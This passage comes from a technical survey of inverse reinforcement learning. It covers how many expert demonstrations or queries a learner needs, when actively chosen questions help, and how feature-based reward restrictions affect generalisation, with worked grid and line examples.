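where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. If Π contains every deterministic policy that doesn't change over time, ln |Π| is n ln m, and the cost is again proportional to n. If the policies can also change at every step, ln |Π| is H times larger.

For example, suppose n = 100, m = 4, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, and the designer wants a shortfall of at most 0.1. By the bound, about 11,400 recorded episodes are enough when the class contains all 4¹⁰⁰ policies, and about 850 are enough when it contains 1,000. Fewer episodes might also be enough in either case, but the comparison shows how much restricting the class can help, provided the expert's policy is among the 1,000.

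A logarithm also appears when the learner can ask about any state it likes. There are at most mᵗ possible sets of answers to t noiseless questions, so the learner can tell at most mᵗ policies apart. To identify any policy in the class it needs

t ≥ ln |Π| / ln m.

For the unrestricted class, this gives a minimum of n again. A modest restriction may lower the minimum only slightly. For example, keeping one in 800 of the 4¹⁰⁰ policies on a 10 × 10 grid lowers it from 100 answers to 96. For the 40 policies that the six single-cell rewards explain on the small grid, the minimum is three. The number of answers actually needed can be higher than the minimum, because there may be no question that splits the remaining policies evenly.

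Foster and colleagues also show a limit to the benefit of querying the expert during episodes. They construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every learner, even one that makes such queries, has a shortfall of at least order H/N on one of the candidates. So no interactive method can beat their bound for all policy classes, even when mistakes are easy to recover from. Interaction can still help when the policy at each step is independent of the policy at the others, the case Rajaraman and colleagues analysed. Being able to ask about any state would also help in the two-policy problem, because two deterministic policies differ in at least one state, and one question about that state reveals which policy the expert follows.

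*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that queries the expert along the learner's own path and needs a class of candidate value functions instead of candidate policies. The number of expert answers it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions. This can mean far fewer answers if the expert often chooses between equally good actions. With two best actions in each of 100 states, there are 2¹⁰⁰ optimal deterministic policies, but they all have the same value function, and a learner that only needs the reward doesn't have to identify which policy the expert follows.

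The benefit has limits. The guarantee requires a number of answers proportional to 1/ε⁴ for a shortfall of ε, so halving the shortfall takes 16 times as many. Viano and colleagues prove that a learner with only recorded episodes can't get the same benefit in general, because the data it needs grows with the number of states or with the complexity of the policy class. They also show that knowing a class that contains the true reward isn't enough by itself, but their learner doesn't know the transitions, whereas the usual IRL learner does. If a class allows any value in any entry of the Q table, the logarithm of its size also grows with n.

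### Learning every compatible reward

Some designers want more than a policy. They want all the rewards that could explain the expert, perhaps because they will use the reward in a different environment and don't want to commit to one candidate too early. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how many samples this takes when the learner can pick any state, action and step. Each sample consists of the expert's action in that state and a random next state. The learner succeeds if every reward in its estimated set is within ε of some truly compatible reward, and vice versa. To succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs at least on the order of

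(H³nm/ε²)(ln(1/δ) + n)

samples in the worst case. If δ = 0.05 and everything else stays fixed, going from 10 states to 100 multiplies this by about 79. For large n the growth is quadratic.

This is much more than one answer per state, but most of the difference comes from having to learn the transitions. For every state and action, the learner has to estimate the probabilities of up to n next states, and errors in those estimates shift the set of compatible rewards gradually. Metelli and colleagues point out that the expert's policy affects the set only through which actions the expert ever takes, not how often. If the learner already knows the transitions and the expert is deterministic, one answer for each state and step gives it the exact set, so nH answers suffice. If the expert is stochastic, the learner has to see every action the expert sometimes takes. The learner needs 59 answers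 in a state to have a 95% chance of seeing an action that the expert takes there 5% of the time.

Metelli and colleagues also analysed a learner that samples every state, action and step equally often. The number of samples it needs matches their lower bound up to logarithmic factors, so in the worst case a better way of choosing what to sample could reduce that number by no more than those factors.

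## Deciding whether choosing the queries will help

Choosing the questions helps most when one answer shows what the expert would do in many other states. In 2009, Lopes and colleagues gave the simple example of a line of 21 states, where the agent's two actions move it one state left or right.

### A line of 21 states

Suppose the reward has a single peak on the line, and a move off either end leaves the agent in place. Ties aside, the expert goes right in every state up to some point and left in every state beyond it. That point can lie in any of the 20 gaps between neighbouring states, or the expert can go the same way along the whole line, so there are 22 possible policies. Asking about the eleventh state rules out half of them, whatever the answer. The learner can then ask about the middle of the remaining stretch, and so on. Because 22 is between 2⁴ = 16 and 2⁵ = 32, the learner needs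 at most five answers, and four are not always enough.

If the reward can be any function of state and action, all 2²¹ = 2,097,152 policies are possible and the learner needs 21 answers. Its questions are no worse than before, but there are many more policies to rule out. In every state, half the policies go left and half go right, so each answer from a reliable expert halves the version space. No question with two possible answers can guarantee to rule out more than half.

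When every policy is a possible answer, the learner has no reason to prefer one question to another, because every state it hasn't asked about splits the remaining policies evenly, as on the six-cell grid. On the line with one peak, 21 of the 22 policies go right at the first state, so a learner that knows this can do better by asking about a different state.

Lopes and colleagues tested their algorithm on the version with one peak. The states went from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with the peak at 0.15. The algorithm began with the expert's actions in the three states at each end, which left 16 gaps where the peak could be, so perfect halving would take four queries. In the run they show, the learner asked about 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 and then had the right policy. They comment that the algorithm was roughly bisecting, although nobody had programmed it to.

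### When good questions exist

Bisection works because the states on a line have an order. In *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, Nowak (2009) looked for a substitute for that order in other problems where each question has two possible answers. Generalised binary search always asks the question that splits the version space most evenly. Singling out one of N candidates takes at least log₂ N answers in the worst case, and Nowak gives conditions under which the algorithm needs at most a constant times that number.

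Nowak's argument starts with two states, one where most of the remaining candidates go right and another where most go left. If a chain of states connects the two, and at most k candidates change their action from each state to the next, the majority switches from right to left somewhere along the chain. Because no more than k candidates change at a time, the split near that point is close to even unless only a few candidates are left, so the learner should query there. Nowak calls a class *k-neighbourly* if such a chain connects every pair of states. With one peak, only one policy changes its action between two neighbouring states, so k = 1.

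The argument also needs states in which the majorities differ, and the *coherence parameter* c* measures whether the class provides them. In the version that Melo and Lopes use for any number of actions, h(x, a) is 1 if candidate h takes action a in state x and −1 if it doesn't. Then

c* = max_a min_μ max_h Σ_x μ(x) h(x, a),

where μ stands for weights on the states that add up to 1. For every action, some choice of weights ensures that no candidate takes that action on more than (1 + c*)/2 of the total weight. The closer c* is to 1, the less this guarantees.

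Melo and Lopes assume that the class is 1-neighbourly, that each candidate has a single best action in every state, and that the learner overestimates how often the expert errs. They prove that after t answers the learner's most probable candidate is wrong with probability at most

|H|(1 − λ)ᵗ, where λ = κ · min{(1 − c*)/2, 1/4}.

Here |H| is the number of candidates, and κ is a number below 1 that depends on how reliable the expert is and how reliable the learner assumes the expert is.

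For example, suppose an expert on the line is right 90% of the time and the learner assumes 75%, which gives κ = 0.4. If the peak lies between the two end states, there are 20 candidates, all of which go right in the first state and left in the last. Putting half the weight on each of those two states gives every candidate a total of 0, so c* is at most 0 and λ = 0.1. The bound falls below 5% after 57 answers. On a line of 2,001 states, nearly a hundred times as many, it falls below 5% after 101 answers, which is less than twice as many.

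### How the unrestricted class fails both conditions

Of the mⁿ policies in the unrestricted class, mⁿ⁻¹ take the same action in states x and y, and the other mⁿ − mⁿ⁻¹ take different actions. On the 21-state line, 1,048,576 policies take different actions in any given pair of states, even neighbouring ones, so the class is far from 1-neighbourly.

The class also contains the constant policies, which take the same action everywhere. The policy that always takes the action "right" gets a total of 1 for that action under any weights, so c* = 1 and λ = 0. However many answers the learner collects, the bound then stays at |H|, which is above 1 and so useless as a bound on a probability.

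The second failure is not always serious. The 22 policies with one peak include "always left" and "always right", so their c* is also 1, yet five answers are enough. The learner can ask about the two end states first, which either reveals a constant policy or rules both out. The bound then applies to the remaining 20. Removing the constant policies from the unrestricted class helps little, because it still contains policies that go right in every state but one. These push c* up to 1 − 2/n, which makes λ = κ/n. Even if the bound applied to a class that isn't 1-neighbourly, it would take about n² ln m / κ answers to fall below 1. On the line that is more than 300 answers, while 21 reliable answers are enough to solve the problem.

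The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Generalised binary search solves the unrestricted class in log₂ N = 21 answers, the fewest possible. Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems*, give four other problems where the algorithm needs only a constant times log N answers, although k is at least √N/2. One is finding how a straight line divides the corners of a convex polygon. Their weaker condition lets any number of candidates change between neighbouring states, as long as each group of those candidates has some question that splits it reasonably well.

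Mussmann and Liang also point out that if a class meets any of these conditions, so does every subset of it, so a guarantee based on them must hold for the hardest subset. The unrestricted class contains every possible subset.

### Two classes of 22 policies

A small policy class doesn't guarantee that choosing the questions will help. In one of the hardest subsets, the expert goes left everywhere on the line, except perhaps in one state where it goes right. This subset has 22 policies, as many as the class with one peak, but the learner may need 21 answers because each "left" rules out only the policy that goes right in that state.

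*Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, by Dasgupta, measures the difference with a *splitting index*, ρ, for questions with two possible answers, like those on the line. The learner needs to tell apart any two policies that disagree in too many states. A question ρ-splits a collection of such pairs if each answer would rule out one or both policies in at least a share ρ of the pairs. The index is the largest ρ that the learner can count on for every such collection, given a reasonable supply of states to choose from. Dasgupta shows that some experts require at least about 1/ρ answers. He also gives a learner that needs at most about d/ρ, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of states in which the class allows every combination of actions.

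With one peak, ρ is 1/2. In the class with one exception, "always left" forms a pair with each of the 21 other policies. If the expert answers "left", that answer breaks up only one of these pairs, so ρ is about 1/21 for a learner that must be right in every state. The unrestricted class contains the same 21 pairs, so its ρ is no higher.

The *star number*, from *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2015), is easier to work out. It is the largest s for which there are a central policy and s states such that, for each of those states, some policy in the class differs from the central one there but agrees with it on the other s − 1. If the expert follows the central policy, the learner can't be certain of it until it has asked about all s states, even with more than two actions. Hanneke and Yang prove that, with reliable answers, the worst case takes at least on the order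 of s answers once the tolerated error is below 1/s, and at most on the order of s times the logarithm of 1 over the tolerated error.

| Class on the 21-state line | Policies | Answers needed in the worst case | Splitting index | Star number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One peak | 22 | 5 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Left everywhere, with at most one exception | 22 | 21 | about 1/21 | 21 |
| Every policy | 2,097,152 | 21 | about 1/21 | 21 |

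With one peak, the two states in the star are those on either side of the point where the expert changes direction. The unrestricted class always has star number n, because changing any policy in a single state gives another policy in the class.

A designer can use the star number to check whether restricting the rewards will reduce the number of queries the learner needs. With ten states, two actions and unstructured transitions, state-only rewards can explain 1,022 of the 1,024 policies. Some policies have all ten of their neighbours (the policies that differ from them in one state) among those 1,022, so the star number is still 10. If the expert follows one of these policies, the learner still has to ask about every state.

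### Finding the policy without being sure of it

These results concern a learner that must know that its policy is right. Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman argue in *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning* that this requirement makes active learning look worse than it is. In the class with at most one exception, a learner that guesses "always left" without making any queries is right in at least 20 of the 21 states. If there is no exception, it already has the correct policy, and the 21 answers only confirm it.

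One example is a learner that must find an unknown interval between 0 and 1, where the answer is "yes" inside the interval and "no" outside it. The learner asks about random points until it gets a "yes", then finds the two ends by binary search. For an interval of width w, the random phase takes about 1/w answers, and the binary searches add a number that grows only logarithmically as the tolerated error shrinks. If the interval is empty, the learner's default guess is right from the start, though no finite number of answers can confirm this.

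A general theorem covers classes with a finite VC dimension. For any passive learner, which takes random examples as they come, there is an active learner that needs a number of answers that grows more slowly as the tolerated error shrinks towards zero. So active learning helps in the limit, even for classes where earlier researchers had thought it useless.

The theorem doesn't apply to the unrestricted class on a finite set of states. It covers only cases where the number of answers a passive learner needs keeps growing as the tolerated error shrinks, and here that number stops growing. If 100 states are equally likely, a learner with an error below 1% has the right action in all of them. About 760 random answers, with repeats allowed, cover all 100 states with 95% confidence, and reducing the tolerated error further doesn't require more. With infinitely many states, the unrestricted class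 has an infinite VC dimension, so the theorem still doesn't apply.

Accepting a guess instead of certainty doesn't help the learner either. "Always left" was a good guess because every candidate was close to it. In the unrestricted class, no policy is close to all the others, so the learner has no such guess.

### Chosen and random questions in numbers

Whether the improvement from active sampling is really negligible with an unrestricted class, as Melo and Lopes concluded, depends on what the learner would do otherwise. With n = 100, m = 4 and an expert who never errs, the formula for expected accuracy gives 94 answers for 95% if the learner never asks about the same state twice. If it draws states at random with repeats, any given state is still missing after t draws with probability (1 − 1/n)ᵗ, so the expected accuracy is

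1 − (1 − 1/m)(1 − 1/n)ᵗ.

This reaches 95% only at t = 270.

| Expected accuracy | Chosen, or random without repeats | Random with repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34 | 41 |
| 75% | 67 | 110 |
| 90% | 87 | 201 |
| 95% | 94 | 270 |
| Every state answered | 100 | about 519 on average |

Saving 176 of 270 answers is substantial, but a learner that picks states at random without repeats saves just as many. It needs no model of the expert and no computation between questions, so the designer can list every question in advance. The same is true of asking about the most important states first, if the designer knows which states the agent will visit most.

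On the line with one peak, most of the saving over random sampling comes from working out what the answers so far imply. If all 22 policies are equally likely, random sampling takes an average of about 14 answers without repeats and 31 with them, because the learner has to happen upon both of the states next to the change of direction. A learner that picks at random but skips every state whose answer it can already deduce takes 5.4. Halving, which picks the best question each time, takes 4.5, so it saves only about one more answer. Dasgupta notes that the naive strategy of skipping deducible answers works in all his positive examples, and he leaves open which problems need more intelligent questions. Evaluations of elaborate query rules should include this naive strategy in the comparison.

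If the expert makes mistakes, the answers can help the learner decide where to ask again, even in the unrestricted class. With an expert who is right 90% of the time, a learner that asked a third time about a state only when the first two answers differed needed about 177 answers to reach 95% accuracy. Always asking a third time takes 230, so reacting to the answers saves about 53. Random sampling with repeats takes about 375. However, the learner still can't predict anything about states it hasn't asked about.

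### The two grid experiments of 2009

Lopes and colleagues compared active and random sampling on two grids, averaging over 50 trials. One was a 15 × 15 grid with a reward of 1 in an unknown goal cell and 0 elsewhere, which gave 225 candidate goals. The active learner needed about a third as many samples as random sampling to reach the same error. That fits the theory, since an answer such as "north" rules out about half of the possible goal cells. At that rate, about eight reliable answers would find the goal. The learner asked about ten states at a time, so it couldn't adapt after each answer, and the experiment may understate how much choosing the queries can help.

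On the 10 × 10 grid, where each cell's reward could vary independently, the learner asked about two states at a time. Choosing those states took extra computation and gave no apparent advantage. The contrast between the two grids is the main experimental support for the argument about rich reward classes, but the second experiment tests that argument only loosely.

One reason is that these state-only rewards can't explain every policy. Another is that the learner was far from ideal. To save time, Lopes and colleagues used an approximate version of their algorithm, which first finds one reward that fits the answers well and then estimates its uncertainty from rewards close to that one. It drew 40 such rewards to represent the uncertainty about 100 unknown numbers. They warn that this local method may represent the uncertainty poorly if very different rewards fit the answers equally well, which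 is likely when every cell's reward can vary freely. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether there was nothing to gain from choosing the queries or whether the learner failed to find the gain.

The paper also doesn't say whether the random baseline could query the same state twice. If it could, a good active learner should have clearly outperformed it at high accuracy just by avoiding repeats, even if the class had been unrestricted, as the table for n = 100 shows. A cleaner test would run the goal-cell reward and the free reward on the same grid, small enough for exact calculation, and include random sampling without repeats.

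### When the learner has to travel to ask

In all these examples the learner could ask about any state at any time. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) studies a learner that doesn't know the transitions and sees the expert's action only in states it visits. Its algorithm, AceIRL, tracks how wrong the estimated reward could be for each state, action and step, and plans the next episodes to reduce the errors that matter for policies that could still be optimal. The reward can be any function of state, action and step with values between 0 and a maximum R.

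As a baseline, they take a learner that can sample any state and action directly and spreads its samples evenly. For an error of at most ε over episodes of H steps, that learner needs at most on the order of

H⁵R²nm/ε²

samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. AceIRL has the same worst-case bound. It achieves this without being able to jump to any state it likes, but the bound is no better than for even sampling. A second bound depends on the problem:

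(H⁴R²nm/ε²) · (ε′/Δ)².

Here Δ is the smallest gap in value between an optimal action and a worse one, and ε′ is the accuracy AceIRL had reached one round before it stopped. This bound is lower than the other when ε′ is less than Δ√H, which is more likely if the best actions are clearly better than the others and the learner revises its plan often. Both bounds are still proportional to n.

In simulations with 50 random seeds, Lindner and colleagues counted the samples each method needed before its shortfall was under 40% of the difference between the best and worst policies. In an environment where four long paths lead away from the start and only one ends at a goal, AceIRL needed about 10,800 samples and random exploration about 17,800. Sampling uniformly with direct access to every state needed only 1,900. When AceIRL revised its plan every 200 episodes instead of every 50, it needed about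 16,200, not much better than random exploration. In environments with random transitions, AceIRL needed 21 samples and random exploration 22. On a small grid, AceIRL needed 48 and random exploration 45.

AceIRL saves samples by more efficiently reaching the states it needs to sample, which helps when the paths to them are long and hardly at all when a random walk soon reaches every state. The savings can't come from predicting the expert's action in one state from its action in another, because AceIRL estimates the expert's policy separately for each state and step. Active exploration may therefore be worthwhile even when every policy is possible, if the learner has to move through the environment to reach states, though direct access to them would help far more.

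### A trial run without the expert

A designer can estimate how much choosing the queries will help before asking the expert anything. The designer draws a reward from the prior, computes its optimal policy, and has a program answer the learner's questions according to that policy, with mistakes if the real expert is likely to make them. The designer then counts how many answers the learner needs with the proposed query rule, with random questions about states still in doubt, and with random questions without repeats. A few hundred such runs show how many answers each method saves on average.

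The trial should use the same approximate inference as the real system, because a query rule can't use connections between states if the approximation misses them. It should also include some runs with policies that differ from a likely one in a single state. These are the hard cases that determine the star number, and they may be too rare under the prior to affect the average.

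## Restricting the reward to a few features or parameters

The usual way to make answers carry over from one state to another is to write the reward as a weighted sum of d features:

r(x, a) = w₁φ₁(x, a) + w₂φ₂(x, a) + … + w_d φ_d(x, a).

The features φ are quantities the designer can compute in any state, such as whether a move ends on a road. The learner only has to find the weights w. Because the same weights apply in every state, whatever the learner finds out about them from one answer also changes its predictions in other states. A formula that isn't a weighted sum has the same effect if it has only a few unknowns. For example, "1 in the goal cell and 0 elsewhere" has one unknown, the position of the goal, and so did the reward with a single peak on the 21-state line.

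### Three terrains on a map of 100 cells

Suppose every cell of a 100-cell map is road, grass or mud, and the expert looks only one step ahead, always moving to the neighbouring cell whose terrain it likes best. The reward uses three features, one per terrain, each equal to 1 if the move ends on that terrain and 0 otherwise. If the expert likes no two terrains equally, only six preference orders are possible. The unrestricted class has 4¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰.

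In a cell that borders road and grass but no mud, the expert's move shows which of the two it prefers, and the learner can then predict the move in every other cell with the same choice. Three comparisons, one for each pair of terrains, give the full ranking and therefore the best moves in all 100 cells. Two are enough if they show that road beats grass and grass beats mud. In a cell that borders all three terrains, the expert's move shows its favourite, and one more comparison ranks the other two. When two neighbouring cells share the best terrain, the learner still can't predict which one the expert will enter, but both moves are optimal.

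The number of comparisons depends on the number of terrains, not the size of the map. Ten terrains have 3,628,800 possible orders, and 22 comparisons are enough to find the right order if the map offers a choice between every pair. If no cell offers a choice between, say, road and mud, the learner doesn't need that preference on this map, though it might on another.

If the expert plans ahead, the learner also has to know how much better one terrain is than another. Suppose γ = 0.9, road is the best terrain and mud the worst. Shifting and scaling a reward don't change the best policies, so the designer can set road to 1 and mud to 0. The only unknown is then the weight g of grass, which lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that from some cell, one route crosses two cells of grass and the other crosses one cell of mud, and both then stay on road forever. The grass route is worth g + 0.9g + 8.1 and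 the mud route is worth 0 + 9, so the expert prefers grass only if g is above 0.47. Whichever route the expert takes, the choice rules out about half of the possible values of g, which applies to every grass cell.

### How few is few enough

With a separate feature for every state and action, a weighted sum can produce any reward at all, and the class is unrestricted again. Well before that point, the restriction stops being useful. Take n states with two actions each, an expert who looks one step ahead, and features with no special structure. The best action in a state depends on which side of a plane through the origin the weights lie, with one plane for each state. A standard formula from geometry gives the number of regions into which n such planes divide the space of weights, and each region corresponds to one policy:

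2 · [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d − 1)],

where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n − 1.

| Features, with 100 states and two actions | Policies in the class | Fewest answers that could identify any one of them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9,902 | 14 |
| 10 | about 3.8 × 10¹² | 42 |
| 50 | 2⁹⁹ | 99 |
| 100 | 2¹⁰⁰ | 100 |

With 100 states, restricting the reward to fifty features excludes only half of all policies and reduces the number of answers needed by at most one. If the expert plans ahead, changing the weights can also change its later moves, so this count of policies no longer applies and the class may be larger.

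The last column gives only a minimum. Even with three features, a learner that has to be certain may need an answer in every state. Suppose the features of the two actions in each state differ by (cos θ, sin θ, 1), with 100 angles θ, one for each state, spaced evenly around a circle. Under the weights (0, 0, 1), the first action is best everywhere. Under (−cos θⱼ, −sin θⱼ, 0.999), the second action is best in state j and the first is best in all others, so the star number is 100.

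The difficulty goes away if we know that each action is best in at least ten states. Asking about every tenth state around the circle will then find both actions, and two binary searches will find where the expert changes from one to the other, for at most 18 answers in total. The terrain map doesn't have this problem, because the same few choices recur all over it.

### Matching the expert's totals

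The best-known method for linear rewards doesn't try to identify the expert's policy. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aimed only to earn about as much as the expert. They assumed features of the state with values between 0 and 1, and weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The *feature expectations* of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy can expect to collect:

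μ(π) = E[ φ(x₀) + γφ(x₁) + γ²φ(x₂) + … ].

On the terrain map, these are the discounted times spent on road, grass and mud. The value of a policy, averaged over starting states, is w · μ(π). If the learner spends the same discounted time on each terrain as the expert does, it earns the same reward whatever the weights are.

The algorithm estimates the expert's totals from recordings and starts a list with an arbitrary policy. It then finds the weights under which the expert beats every listed policy by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the list. It repeats these steps until the margin is at most ε. Some mixture of the listed policies then comes within ε of the expert's totals. Following a mixture means drawing one policy at the start and using it throughout. A person can also choose a policy by inspecting at most d + 1 of them.

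For a shortfall of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

N ≥ [2d / (ε(1 − γ))²] · ln(2d/δ)

recordings. The number of states doesn't appear, because the learner estimates only d averages. (It also has to know the transitions or be able to estimate them separately.) Lazzati and Metelli give a bound that does depend on the states. It counts the recordings needed until every state the expert visits has come up at least once, so rarely visited states push it up.

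With three terrains, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 2,900 recordings, whether the map has 100 cells or a million. That is far more than three questions, partly because the learner can't choose informative cells when it learns from recordings, and partly because the bound is conservative. Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a grid of 128 × 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions with one feature each. With γ = 0.99 and a tolerated shortfall of 10% of the maximum value, the formula gives about 100,000 recordings, but in the experiment a few were enough to approach the expert's performance.

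The same experiment also tested a learner that restricted the policy instead of the reward, using the same action probabilities throughout each region. It did better at first than copying the expert cell by cell, but it never reached the expert's performance, because a good route often requires different moves within one region. A learner that instead assumes a constant reward within each region can still plan such a route.

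Abbeel and Ng say their algorithm can perform about as well as the expert but may not recover the expert's reward function, and their driving simulator gives an example. One of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, and the algorithm imitated all five recognisably. The learned weight on collisions was −0.08 for a careful driver and 0.23 for one who tried to hit other cars. But it was also slightly positive, at 0.009, for a driver who kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars. A designer who read that weight as a motive would conclude that this driver wanted to hit other cars. The performance guarantee is also an average over the starting states, so it doesn't ensure the right action in states the expert rarely enters.

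### When the designer knows which features are good

A learner that matches a poor expert will be about as poor. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire avoid this by using the designer's knowledge of whether each feature is good or bad. After reversing the sign of the bad ones, they can assume that no weight is negative and that the weights sum to 1. They then treat learning as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights that make it look worst compared with the expert. The learner's best guaranteed advantage in this game, v*, is never negative, and the resulting policy earns at least

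(the expert's value) + v* − ε.

Suppose an expert walks through mud beside a good road. If the designer knows that road is good and mud is bad, a policy that spends more time on the road and less in the mud beats the expert under all permitted weights, and v* is positive. The method also works without an expert, by finding the policy that does best under the worst permitted weights. A designer who doesn't know the signs can enter every feature twice, once with each sign. But then any departure from the expert's totals makes the learner do worse than the expert under some weights, so v* is 0 and the learner can only match the expert.

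The number of recordings in their bound grows with ln d instead of d ln d:

N ≥ [2 / (ε′(1 − γ))²] · ln(2d/δ), where ε′ is at most ε/3.

For the 64-feature grid, this gives about 14,000 recordings instead of 100,000 if the other approximation errors are negligible. With fewer than nine features, the older formula gives the smaller number. Syed and Schapire believe their sharper analysis also covers the earlier algorithm, so the reduction isn't a reason to prefer the game. The game does take less computing time, because the number of planning problems to solve grows with ln d instead of d ln d.

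### Fitting the weights to the expert's actions

Neu and Szepesvári (2012) point out in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee depends on the scale of the features. A small gap between the learner's and the expert's totals for a feature is harmless only if the weight on that feature isn't enormous. One of their test problems, about sailing a boat across a lake in changing winds, has five weights between −1 and −4 and a sixth of −100,000. The designer would have to divide them all by 100,013 to make their absolute values sum to 1. A guarantee that the learner falls short by at most 0.01 after that division allows a shortfall of about 1,000 in the original units, which is hundreds of times the penalty for an ordinary stretch of sailing.

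Their own method searches for the reward parameters whose policy best reproduces the expert's recorded actions. For any setting of the parameters θ, the program solves the MDP, turns the Q values into action probabilities with the exponential formula, and measures the squared difference from the expert's action frequencies. Improving θ requires the derivative of each Q value with respect to each parameter, which can also be computed by planning. The derivative of Q(x, a) with respect to θₖ is the action value of the current best policy when the reward is replaced by its derivative with respect to θₖ. For a linear reward, this is the discounted total of feature k after taking action a in state x. The method also works for nonlinear rewards whose derivatives exist and stay bounded. For example, the position of a goal could be a parameter if the reward falls off smoothly around it.

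Neu and Szepesvári compared the two approaches on a 10 × 10 grid with five features and ten recordings of 100 steps each. The natural-gradient version of their method, which adjusts its steps to how strongly the parameters affect the policy, had an average error of 0.005, compared with 0.047 for the margin algorithm. When random noise distorted the features, the errors were 0.016 and 0.247, respectively. A linear transformation of the features, which leaves the true reward expressible, hardly affected the natural-gradient version but raised the margin algorithm's error to 0.070. These errors measure disagreement with the expert's actions, which only their method minimises directly. The results also don't establish a bound on how much reward the learner will earn.

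### Whether linear structure is enough

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) showed in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that linear structure is not enough to find every reward compatible with the expert efficiently. They assumed a *linear MDP*, in which the transition probabilities and the reward are both weighted sums of d known features. Even if the expert is deterministic and the learner can query any state, the number of queries must grow in proportion to n.

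The proof uses a one-step problem with a single feature, equal to 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. If the expert takes the first action in every state, any weight of zero or more fits. If the expert takes the second action in just one state, the weight must be at most zero to fit that state and at least zero to fit the others, so only zero fits. To tell these two experts apart, the learner has to find the state where they differ, which could be any state.

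Only the all-zero reward explains the second expert. If the designer admits only strictly optimal policies, the class shrinks to "always the first action" and "always the second", and one answer decides between them. This particular proof therefore shows how much harder learning becomes when ties are allowed. But requiring strict optimality doesn't solve the problem in general, because in the circle example every exception has a non-trivial reward of its own and the learner still has to check all 100 states.

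Lazzati and colleagues also show that assuming nearby states have similar features doesn't help, because the features in their proof are already identical in all states. The learner still has no way to infer the expert's choice in one state from its choices in others.

Their way out is to ask an easier question. Instead of requiring a reward to make the expert exactly optimal, they measure how far the expert falls short of the best possible total under it. Suppose an expert who values a muffin at 1, a cake at 0.99 and soup at −1 always takes the muffin. A candidate reward that swaps the values of muffin and cake leaves the expert only 0.01 short, and one that gives 1 to soup and −1 to the others leaves it 2 short. An algorithm called CATY-IRL estimates this shortfall for any reward the designer proposes. With linear rewards, it needs on the order of

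(H³d/ε²) · ln(1/δ)

recordings, ignoring other logarithmic factors. Without them, nm replaces d. For 10,000 states, four actions and ten features, the two bounds differ by a factor of 4,000.

A small shortfall is weak evidence about options the expert turns down. A reward that gives 0.99 to the muffin, −1 to the cake and 1 to soup also leaves the expert only 0.01 short, although it is badly wrong about both cake and soup. Linear rewards reduce only the number of demonstrations needed. If the learner must also discover the transitions, the work of doing so still grows with n unless the transitions are linear too. Lazzati and colleagues consider that assumption too strong for many real problems, and they ran no experiments.

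A longer version, *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025), extends the negative result to experts who are suboptimal by an amount within a known range, and to other ways of approximating large problems. CATY-IRL achieves the same rates with such experts. When the learner has only recordings and cannot explore the environment, the guarantees cover only problems small enough to list every state.

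### Policies that no weights explain

A restricted class of rewards can generalise because it rules out some policies, but these may include the expert's. Melo, Lopes and Ferreira warned in 2010 that a parameterised class may contain no non-trivial reward that makes a given policy optimal.

Suppose the expert on the terrain map chooses road over grass in one cell, grass over mud in another and mud over road in a third. The first two choices require road to be worth at least as much as mud, and the third requires the opposite. All three weights must then be equal, which makes every move optimal. The expert may have had a sensible reason for avoiding the road in the third cell, such as a dog beside it, but none of the features represent it.

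If the expert looks one step ahead, the designer can test for this with a linear program. For each answer "a in x" and every other action b in x, it requires

w · [φ(x, a) − φ(x, b)] ≥ 1.

If no weights satisfy all these constraints, no reward in the class makes the answers strictly optimal. For an expert who plans, Ng and Russell's condition provides the same test for a complete policy.

Each of the expert's actions must be compared only with the actions rejected in the same state. Lazzati and colleagues propose a condition that pools the features of all the expert's actions and looks for a plane that separates them from the features of all rejected actions. If there is no such plane, they conclude that only the zero reward fits, which is too strict. Suppose there is one feature, and the expert chooses an action with feature value 1 over one with 2/3 in one state, and 1/3 over 0 in another.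 No threshold separates 1 and 1/3 from 2/3 and 0, but a weight of 1 explains both choices.

When the test fails, either the expert made a mistake or a feature is missing. Asking the expert again in the conflicting states usually shows which, because only a missing feature causes the conflict every time.

### Choosing the features

A missing feature is usually worse than a superfluous one, because more data can drive an irrelevant feature's weight towards zero but can't supply a distinction the features don't make. If the true reward lies slightly outside the class, Abbeel and Ng add a loss proportional to the largest error in the reward. Going from 10 features to 20 multiplies the number of recordings by about 2.2 in their formula at δ = 0.05, but adds only about 12% in Syed and Schapire's. The designer can therefore include doubtful features as long as d stays far below n, and should then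 count the policies or test pairs of states to check that the class still excludes most combinations of actions.

It also helps to ask the expert what it pays attention to before asking what it would do. Features that describe the consequences of a move, such as the terrain it leads to, recur in many states and apply on a new map, unlike features that refer to particular places, such as "cell 37". Where the designer knows that more of a feature is always better, recording the sign of its weight restricts the class further without requiring more answers from the expert. A feature whose weight could be thousands of times larger than the rest needs rescaling, or the learner may treat a disastrous difference as negligible.

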